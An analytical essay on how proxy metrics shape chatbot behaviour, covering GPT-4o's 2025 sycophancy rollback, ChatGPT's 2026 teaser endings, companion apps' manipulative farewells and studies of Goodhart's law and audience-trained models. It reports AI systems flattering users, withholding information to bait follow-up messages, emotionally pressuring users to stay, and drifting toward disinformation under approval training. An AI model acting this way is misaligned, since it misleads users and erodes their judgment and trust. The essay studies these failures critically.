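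Users express their opinions by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or by choosing between two responses shown side by side. They can't rate every response a model writes in training, so developers commonly train a second model to predict what people would say. One standard method gives each response a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is:

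P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of people prefer a flattering response to a candid one, the flattering response scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training only to maximize this score would push the model toward flattery in every such case, even though 40% of people preferred candor. OpenAI did not say whether it uses this formula.

OpenAI combines several signals, and the result depends on their relative weights. The next table gives invented scores for two replies to someone who has shared a weak business plan. The "primary signal" covers every signal except user feedback.

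| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User feedback | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Total if feedback counts for 20% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Total if feedback counts for 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Total if feedback counts for 70% | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once feedback counts for more than 60% of the total. Below that point, giving feedback more weight narrows the gap but leaves the candid reply ahead. A developer could therefore make several changes that each seem harmless when tested alone but together put the flattering reply ahead.

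### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since updated several times. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

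OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal rather than the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

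Lowe also took the announcement to mean that OpenAI had never used thumbs data as a reward before. The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, makes this less clear, because it describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something OpenAI ordinarily uses to teach its models. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had used the feedback in some other way until April, for example to choose training examples, but neither statement explains this.

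According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health, and that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

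### The tests and the warning

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results of these offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. In A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and usage patterns.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter more and then do better in a test that counts them. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

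OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, a step it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discourages it. But none of the tests required before launch measured flattery.

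The company had to choose between favorable numbers and the impressions of a few testers, and it launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The change quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

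In its first statement, on April 29, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it collected feedback so as to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer statement, on May 2, concentrated on the launch process. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let some users try certain models before release, and to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good.

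That last promise addresses the mistake more directly than the first statement's plan does. Long-term satisfaction would be a better target than a thumbs-up if OpenAI could measure it, but people who enjoy flattery might still say they are satisfied months later. A rule that lets testers' doubts stop a launch doesn't require a flawless measure, though managers must be willing to hold back a model that users like.

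### Whether users rate flattery higher

In its explanation, OpenAI assumes that people reward flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with 2,405 American participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first measured how often 11 widely used models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do.

The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also affirmed 47% of the statements in a second set, which described deception, illegality or other potentially harmful behavior.

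The paper reports that people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of ordinary requests for advice, and that models did so 48% more. The 48% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the average model at about 87%. The rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected the action. For the typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies to the advice questions, so most of its advice did neither.

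In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers set up either to affirm them or not. The affirming model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

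The next table gives the estimated effect of the affirming replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
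| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. These differences are modest but consistent, and training can amplify a modest preference that applies to many conversations. A company that collected only ratings would see an improvement but miss the results in the last two rows, because it does not normally ask users whether they still intend to apologize.

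In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

Asking users whether an answer was honest might not expose the problem either, because participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but this did not significantly reduce the reply's effect on their judgment.

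The first experiment also compared a warm, human-like tone with a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. OpenAI's testers had been watching for changes in tone in April 2025, but a model can also flatter users in a neutral tone, so making it less gushing would not necessarily improve its advice.

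The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer hearing they were right to hearing they were wrong, but don't show whether they prefer flattery to a tactful answer that takes no side. The live chats also had no outside judgment of who was at fault, so the model may have been right to affirm some participants.

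Participants also reported only whether they intended to return, not whether they did. OpenAI's April update provides some evidence from real users, who liked it at first in the A/B test. But many users objected once everyone had the new model, so a preference measured over one conversation may not last.

### The teaser endings of March 2026

OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by the time teaser endings drew attention. On March 3, 2026, the company released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised smoother conversations with fewer needless refusals and caveats.

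Complaints began within days. In *Ask HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, the user cedarscarlett wrote that older versions ended by listing a few related topics they could discuss, while GPT-5.3 gave vague warnings about what might go wrong without some further piece of information. One reply to a programming question offered "two small tweaks" that would greatly improve the results, without naming either. Another offered an architecture that "removes 90% of path headaches".

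On March 7, Reddit users began sharing similar endings, which MediaCat collected in *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. One reply, about a layered haircut called a wolf cut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it. Another offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes. Within two days, users had posted several guides on how to tell ChatGPT to stop.

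Chatbots have long ended replies with offers of more help, which can be useful. A teaser differs from a useful offer in how much it reveals. A user who reads "I can also explain how to layer a wolf cut for curly hair" knows what the next reply would contain, and can ignore the offer if their hair is straight. The line about the stylists' mistake opens a curiosity gap, because the user can't tell whether the mistake matters without sending another message. The user may also reasonably wonder why a complete answer left it out.

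Users who asked for the promised information reported different results. Cedarscarlett found some of it useful, though ChatGPT could have included it the first time instead of making people ask again. Some users in MediaCat's report said that the information did not exist, which would make the teaser false, or that ChatGPT never supplied it. The complaints do not show which outcome was more common.

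Milder versions of the habit had appeared in OpenAI's announcement, which compared answers from GPT-5.3 Instant with answers from the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to show the improvement. The new model's answer about a baseball signing ended by offering to explain why the off-season had felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal" about the sport's future. The older model's answer closed with a similar offer, which suggests that the habit predates GPT-5.3, at least in a weak form. In its commentary, OpenAI praised the new answer's relevance and did not mention either ending, so whoever chose the examples presumably saw nothing wrong with the endings.

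On March 16, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Facebook used almost the same phrase as the second example to illustrate clickbait in 2016. The first can also begin an ordinary offer, so the update may have targeted more than hints at withheld information.

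The note is one sentence long and omits where the phrasing came from, how many replies contained it, and how large the reduction was. OpenAI had not responded to MediaCat's request for comment, and it does not appear to have explained the cause since. After the flattery episode, by contrast, it had published two detailed statements within a week.

### Evidence on the cause

The fullest outside test appears in a blog post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, by a researcher who was about to join the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The researcher argued that ChatGPT's teasers were more likely to come from a change to the system prompt than from reinforcement learning, which some people had suggested as the cause.

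The main evidence comes from running models without any system prompt. The researcher asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to produce teasers often on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 replies contained one. The researcher then gave eight models a random selection of questions from a standard test set and had another model sort the replies:

| Model | Replies | Offered extra work | Teaser endings |
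|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 0 |

The sorting model had flagged three replies as teasers, but the researcher read them and judged that they were not. GPT-5.3 Chat gave no teasers in 126 replies, but its true rate on such questions could still be as high as about 2%. For the question about raking, the 450 replies put the upper limit at about 0.7%. Both figures are far too low to explain why users kept seeing teasers.

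Offers of extra work were common even without a system prompt, especially from OpenAI's two smaller models, so the habit seems to come from training. A system prompt could have turned plain offers into hints, for instance by telling the model to make its follow-ups more engaging. This wording is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the prompt. The researcher also acknowledged that training might have left a tendency that the prompt brought out by accident.

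The timing also supports this explanation. The researcher got teasers on the website on March 16 but could not get any on March 17. Judging by posts on Twitter, teasers had also appeared in several ChatGPT models at about the same time and then disappeared from all of them. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but one shared instruction easily could. OpenAI had shown in April 2025 that it could change a system prompt within hours. However, the researcher called the Twitter evidence speculative, and the post does not say how many times the researcher tried the question each day.

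Two details in the release notes fit this explanation less well. In the March 16 note, OpenAI mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant, not the other models that people had complained about. In January 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, it titled the note a "System Prompt Update", but it did not use that label in March. This is slight evidence, since OpenAI may not label such changes consistently, but the company may have changed the model itself. The version available to outside developers may also have differed from the one on the website.

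Another possibility, which MediaCat suggested, is that OpenAI's system came to favor teasers because people in tests sent more follow-up messages after them. This could happen through a reward signal, or if the company A/B tested two system prompts and kept the one that led to more messages. The second route would involve no training, and the experiments without a system prompt could not rule it out. MediaCat offered no evidence for either route.

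No one outside OpenAI seems to have measured how common teasers were on the website before and after the update. The raking question shows that they became rarer for one prompt and one user. A proper estimate would require asking ChatGPT itself a varied set of questions before and after March 16, and the earlier replies are no longer available unless somebody saved them.

### Complaints about later models

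GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default model on May 5, 2026. OpenAI said the new model gave more direct answers and asked "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". Such questions are a broader category than teasers, and OpenAI again gave no figures.

At least one user found that the broader habit persisted. In *Serious Report*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a high-school teacher wrote that GPT-5.6, like GPT-5.5, ended a large share of its replies with two or three suggested next steps. When the teacher asked how to turn the suggestions off, the reply also ended with one. Custom instructions, which let users tell ChatGPT how to behave, did not stop them.

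These endings named what they were offering, so they were not teasers like those in March. The teacher objected that they interrupted a plan the user already had. Another forum member suspected that personalization settings or memory were partly responsible, but the teacher replied that adjusting the settings had only made things worse. A single complaint can't show how widespread the problem was, but it suggests that the pressure to continue remained after the hints were removed.

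OpenAI has since moved some suggestions out of the reply. In October 2026 it began testing a feature in Codex, its programming tool, that suggests the user's next message in the input box. Users can turn it off in the settings, the kind of control the teacher had asked for in ChatGPT.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

The complaints about ChatGPT do not show whether teasers kept people talking. Better evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells from users of six popular apps and the chatbots' replies.

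About four in ten replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Some appealed to the user's guilt or implied that the user needed permission to go. Others played on the fear of missing out. For example, a companion might mention that it had taken a selfie and ask whether the user wanted to see it before leaving. This closely resembles a teaser ending, except that it comes after the user has decided to stop.

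The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. The manipulative ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious about what the companion was hinting at or because they were angry and wanted to object, not out of enjoyment.

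The multiple is large partly because people who receive a plain farewell have little reason to write anything more. It also includes irritated replies, so a company that looked only at the number of messages could not distinguish a person telling the chatbot to stop from one enjoying the conversation. Some of the tactics also made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app.

The results show that a hook can prolong a conversation, but the effect may not be the same size in ChatGPT. Someone who asks about a haircut has no relationship with the chatbot and can close the window without saying goodbye.

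### What OpenAI says about time spent

Many of the people who complained in March assumed that OpenAI wanted to keep them in the app. The company has denied having that goal. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that it did pay attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

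Whether people return is a better sign of value than how many minutes they spend, because a person who gets a quick answer may come back tomorrow. But flattery can raise return rates too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming replies made people about 13% more likely to say they would return, even though the replies damaged their judgment of their own conflicts. OpenAI had also listed "usage patterns" among the results it examined in A/B tests in 2025. It did not specify which patterns, so a company that doesn't train its models to increase time spent might still prefer a version people use more.

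Advertising made the question more urgent. In January 2026 OpenAI published five principles for its plans to show ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* lists them as mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. Cedarscarlett linked to OpenAI's post about these plans as a denial that the company optimized for time spent, but still thought the new endings were a deliberate attempt to keep people in the app.

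The advertising test began on February 9, 2026, for some logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. More expensive plans had no ads. OpenAI (2026) stated that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and added in the release notes that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. These assurances are about whether advertisers can affect what ChatGPT recommends, and do not directly address whether replies should encourage another message, which could give ChatGPT another chance to show an ad.

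MediaCat pointed to low usage as a reason OpenAI might want more messages. It cited an analyst who read OpenAI data as showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Advertisers would pay more to reach people who used ChatGPT more often.

The complaints became prominent about a month after the test began, and several commenters on Hacker News blamed the ads. The dates alone can't support that conclusion, because OpenAI also released two new models in the first week of March. Its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant also included an answer from the previous model that already ended with a mild teaser. A higher rate of teasers on plans with ads than on those without would be some evidence of a connection. But a system prompt shared by every plan would have produced teasers equally for people who never saw an ad.

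## Whether flattery and teasers are the same failure as clickbait

Clickbait spread because feeds used clicks as a proxy for what readers valued. Flattery arose the same way, with users' ratings as the proxy. Teaser endings resemble clickbait more closely than flattery does, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they also came from relying on a proxy.

| | Clickbait | Flattery | Teaser endings |
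|---|---|---|---|
| What is the proxy? | Clicks, in place of reader value | Thumbs-up clicks and choices between replies, in place of good answers | Unknown, possibly ratings or further messages |
| Who adapts to it? | Publishers, by rewriting headlines | OpenAI's model, through training | Unknown: the model through training, or staff who write its instructions |
| When does the user judge? | Before reading the article | After reading the reply but before acting on it | After reading the reply but before seeing what it withholds |
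| Who can correct it? | Facebook can demote a headline, but only the publisher can rewrite it | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### The case for sameness

Clickbait and flattery both improve a company's metrics without giving the user anything more. A headline that hides who fell on the red carpet may draw extra clicks, but the article is the same. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel, although those replies left them less willing to make peace.

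Teasers probably work this way too, judging by De Freitas and colleagues' experiments with companion apps. When the companion answered a goodbye with a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When it said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they left, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Curiosity, not enjoyment, helped explain the increase, and the researchers trace it to the same information gap that Loewenstein described.

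ChatGPT's teasers also take the form of curiosity-gap headlines. One teaser collected by MediaCat UK offered "a foolproof method that all the fashion photographers use" without describing it. Sending a message takes only slightly more effort than clicking a link.

Flattery and teasers could even raise the same measure, conversation length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations tended to continue longer after the chatbot described something as having grand significance. This correlation may not be causal, because a person excited by an idea may both invite such remarks and keep talking. But a company that rewarded long conversations could unintentionally reward both flattery and teasers.

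### Many publishers and one owner

Clickbait involved two parties with different interests. Facebook decided what the feed rewarded, and thousands of publishers competed for the reward. A publisher that gave up clickbait risked losing readers to one that didn't. Facebook could change the ranking but then had to wait for publishers to respond. The German newspapers in Lischka and Garz's study showed no measurable response to the 2014 update.

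OpenAI chooses the reward signals, trains the model and releases the result. Publishers already wanted traffic and looked for ways to get it, whereas ChatGPT began to flatter users because training made well-rated replies more likely. No outside party had to discover that flattery earned good ratings, and none obstructed OpenAI when it withdrew the update within days.

When the same company produces the content and runs the platform, it can correct problems faster, but there is no separate platform to check the producer. Facebook had reason to act against clickbait because the publisher kept the advertising revenue from the article while Facebook was left with an annoyed user. If extra messages make money for a chatbot company, it profits from the same teasers it would have to remove.

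Competition could put chatbot companies under some of the same pressure publishers faced. If people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, a company that trains a more candid one may lose users to a rival. It is unclear how strong this pressure is, since people also complained loudly about both ChatGPT's flattery and its teasers.

### Ratings that come after reading

People click on a headline before reading the article, but they rate a chatbot's reply after reading it. This difference matters most for designing a remedy, because Facebook's answer to clickbait in 2014 was to look at what people did after they clicked, and flattery would pass that kind of check. Someone who receives a flattering reply is likely to read to the end, rate it well, and perhaps show it to a friend.

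The rating may still come too early. A user can rate praise for a weak business plan today and lose money on the plan next year. Fortune quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who guessed that flattery in GPT-4o was a "New Coke phenomenon" arising from A/B tests of different personalities. New Coke, a 1985 reformulation of Coca-Cola, beat the original in taste tests but then provoked a customer backlash. People may similarly enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after many replies.

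Clicks and ratings therefore share a weakness, because the company records both before the user knows what the article or reply was worth. A user finds out within a minute whether an article was worth the click, but it can take months to find out whether advice about a marriage or a business was good, and some people never do. A platform can easily wait a minute before scoring a link, but a developer that waited months to score each reply would learn very slowly.

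A teaser in a chatbot's reply is like a headline in that the user has to decide whether to send another message before seeing what the teaser promised. The user can judge the rest of the reply fairly, having already read it. If the promised tip turns out to be worthless, the disappointment may show in the rating of the next reply, provided the user rates it.

### Which kind of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the most favorable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If value and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a post that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than the average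 post. A feed that ranks a vague headline above a more useful one makes this kind of mistake, even if neither publisher was thinking about the ranking.

The extremal kind occurs when optimization reaches a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, somebody changes the measure without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades by altering the records. The adversarial kind involves other agents with their own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money.

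Clickbait was mainly a cobra effect, an incentive that backfired. Facebook rewarded clicks with reach, and publishers found a way to get clicks without a better story. The fake play buttons of 2017 were another cobra effect.

Flattery seems to be a regressional failure at first and an extremal one later. Among ordinary replies, people probably prefer the more useful ones, with some bias toward those that agree with them. A model trained lightly on these ratings would pick up a little of that bias. Stronger training could produce replies far more flattering than any people had originally rated, and for those a thumbs-up might be almost no evidence of quality. OpenAI has not published the data needed to tell how much each kind of failure contributed in April 2025. The difference matters because a developer can correct for ordinary noise by discounting high scores, whereas *Embedded Agency*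 says that extremal failures often occur with little or no warning.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad, and that it is defined by the agents involved while the other categories are defined statistically. As a result, the categories can overlap. Clickbait is both adversarial and causal, since publishers are adversaries who use a causal trick. Clickbait and flattery break the proxy in similar ways, but the agents responsible are different, and the choice of remedy depends mostly on who is responsible.

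El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. Flattery that makes people less willing to apologize would be an example of the strong form. A teaser that postpones a useful tip by one message mostly wastes time, but it could do harm if it postponed a safety warning.

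Teasers can't be classified until their cause is known. If training rewarded the model when users sent more messages, teasers belong with flattery. If an employee told the model to be more engaging and the instruction worked badly, the failure may not have involved a proxy.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to please an audience makes it less truthful. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: advertising a product from its Amazon description, campaigning for a political candidate from a biography, and writing a social media post about a news article. They instructed the models to be truthful.

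For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different backgrounds, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. Afterward, GPT-4o compared new messages with the source material and flagged problems. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

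| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

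The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. The trained model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons, and disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. That increase is serious but much less dramatic than the percentage. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require falsehood.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education and income, flagged problems increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 when they used biographies. Populism and product misrepresentation still rose every time, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive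 marketing. Those two figures come from different training methods, and the abstract's election figures come from different models.

Real people also preferred the trained model's advertising, choosing its version in 520 of 925 pairs of product descriptions by Llama (56.2%). This confirms that the training made Llama more persuasive. It doesn't show that false claims were the reason, because the trained model's descriptions may have been better written in other ways.

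The experiment combines features of clickbait and chatbot training. One developer trained the model, as at OpenAI, and no publisher was searching for tricks. But the audience saw only the finished messages and could not check them, much like people reading headlines. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A buyer might notice a false claim on opening the package, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might reduce the problem.

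The parallel with teasers is weaker. Serra-Garcia's freelancers, who were paid for attention, mostly left facts out, but El and Zou checked only for false or harmful content, not for omissions. Their results therefore support the claim that training on approval can produce exaggeration, but don't show whether it also makes models withhold information.

### Signals from after the exchange

Facebook's 2014 approach would work for chatbots only if a developer finds a better measure than whether the user sends another message. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap. If the chatbot gives a complete reply, 10 of them send a follow-up message and 80 fix the tap. If it holds back a step, 40 send a follow-up and still 80 fix the tap. Total messages, including the original questions, rise from 110 to 140, but taps fixed per message fall from 0.73 to 0.57.

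A reward for results per message would discourage teasers. It would also penalize a tutor who guides a student through a problem in a dozen short exchanges, just as Facebook's measure of time spent away from the site risked penalizing publishers of very short news. The developer also usually doesn't know whether the user fixed the tap, so it would have to ask.

To detect flattery, a survey would have to ask users later what happened instead of how satisfied they were. Users could report whether they apologized to a friend or whether their business found customers. Few people would answer, and those who did might not be typical. The survey could still show that a new model gives worse advice than the old one, even if the answers came too late and covered too few conversations to train on.

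### Classifiers for chatbot replies

Headline classifiers apply more easily to teasers than to flattery. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that checks conversations for "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers and "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". The latter is close to Facebook's definition of withholding, and a judge can often recognize it from the reply alone.

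Under the same instructions, phrases such as "I'm always here for you" and "Feel free to reach out anytime" also count as engagement hooks. These phrases may encourage dependence in a companion app, but they are only polite at the end of an answer about tax forms. A count of all engagement hooks would therefore overstate the number of teasers.

Flattery is more like exaggeration, which a classifier can't judge without the article. "This is an excellent plan" is flattery only if the plan is poor, so the judge needs to see the user's work and be able to assess it. In some subjects there is little to assess. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, where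 judges are also likely to disagree about how much agreement is warranted.

A chatbot company can use a classifier in ways that Facebook could not. It can remove a teaser before the user sees it, and a mistake would delete one sentence rather than reduce a publisher's traffic. Using the classifier as part of the reward is riskier because training would then favor any teasers it missed. The model could learn to hint in new words without anyone intending to evade the rule. A developer that wants an accurate count of teasers should count them with a separate classifier that isn't used in training.

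### Changes to the reward

Facebook's ranking changes had to make clickbait unprofitable for publishers, and a training penalty similarly has to outweigh what a teaser adds to a reply's score. If a teaser raises the expected score by 0.05, the penalty must be larger than that, since subtracting 0.03 would still leave the teaser ahead. The developer can measure both numbers itself, without having to guess what a publisher earns from a click.

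Reducing the weight on users' ratings would address flattery more directly, although developers also use ratings to find confusing or unhelpful answers. In October 2026, 18 months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was still working on the problem, and changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and reduce "overly flattering language", according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes the company's announcements. The change covered users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, but not the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI could evidently choose which users got the correction, whereas Facebook never had that much control over headlines. OpenAI did not say whether it had changed the reward.

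### What would settle the cause of the teasers

Nobody has shown publicly that a reward for further messages produced the teasers. At least two other explanations are plausible. People who rate replies may like offers of help, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to end with an offer, then drift from naming the help to hinting at it. Or OpenAI may have added an instruction to the system prompt, as *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues.

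OpenAI may also have been answering complaints. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant, it promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and wrote that the update reflected user feedback. If users disliked replies that stopped short, it would have been natural to encourage the model to suggest a next step. However, "dead ends" may refer only to refusals.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations with records it presumably has:

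| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A reward for further messages | Retraining the same model without that reward makes teasers rarer |
| Raters who like offers of help | Raters score a reply higher when it ends with an offer, and training on those scores produces teasers |
| An instruction in the system prompt | The same model produces teasers with the system prompt of early March and stops when OpenAI removes the instruction |

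Finding the instruction in the system prompt would not rule out a proxy, because OpenAI might have chosen that prompt in an A/B test that counted messages. To settle this, OpenAI would have to release its A/B test results and explain which of them determined its choice.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) examines why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, had increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It concludes that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". This case shows that a habit can emerge from training without serving any commercial purpose. A similar account of the teasers would answer most of the open questions.

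Outsiders could narrow down the possible causes of teasers by giving people the same answer with one of three endings: no offer, a plain offer that names the extra help, or a teaser. They would record the ratings, the number of further messages, and whether people solved their problem. If teasers drew more messages but lower ratings than a plain offer, ratings would be an unlikely cause, leaving message counts or an instruction. If teasers raised both, the experiment would show that either measure could reward them, but it could not separate the explanations.
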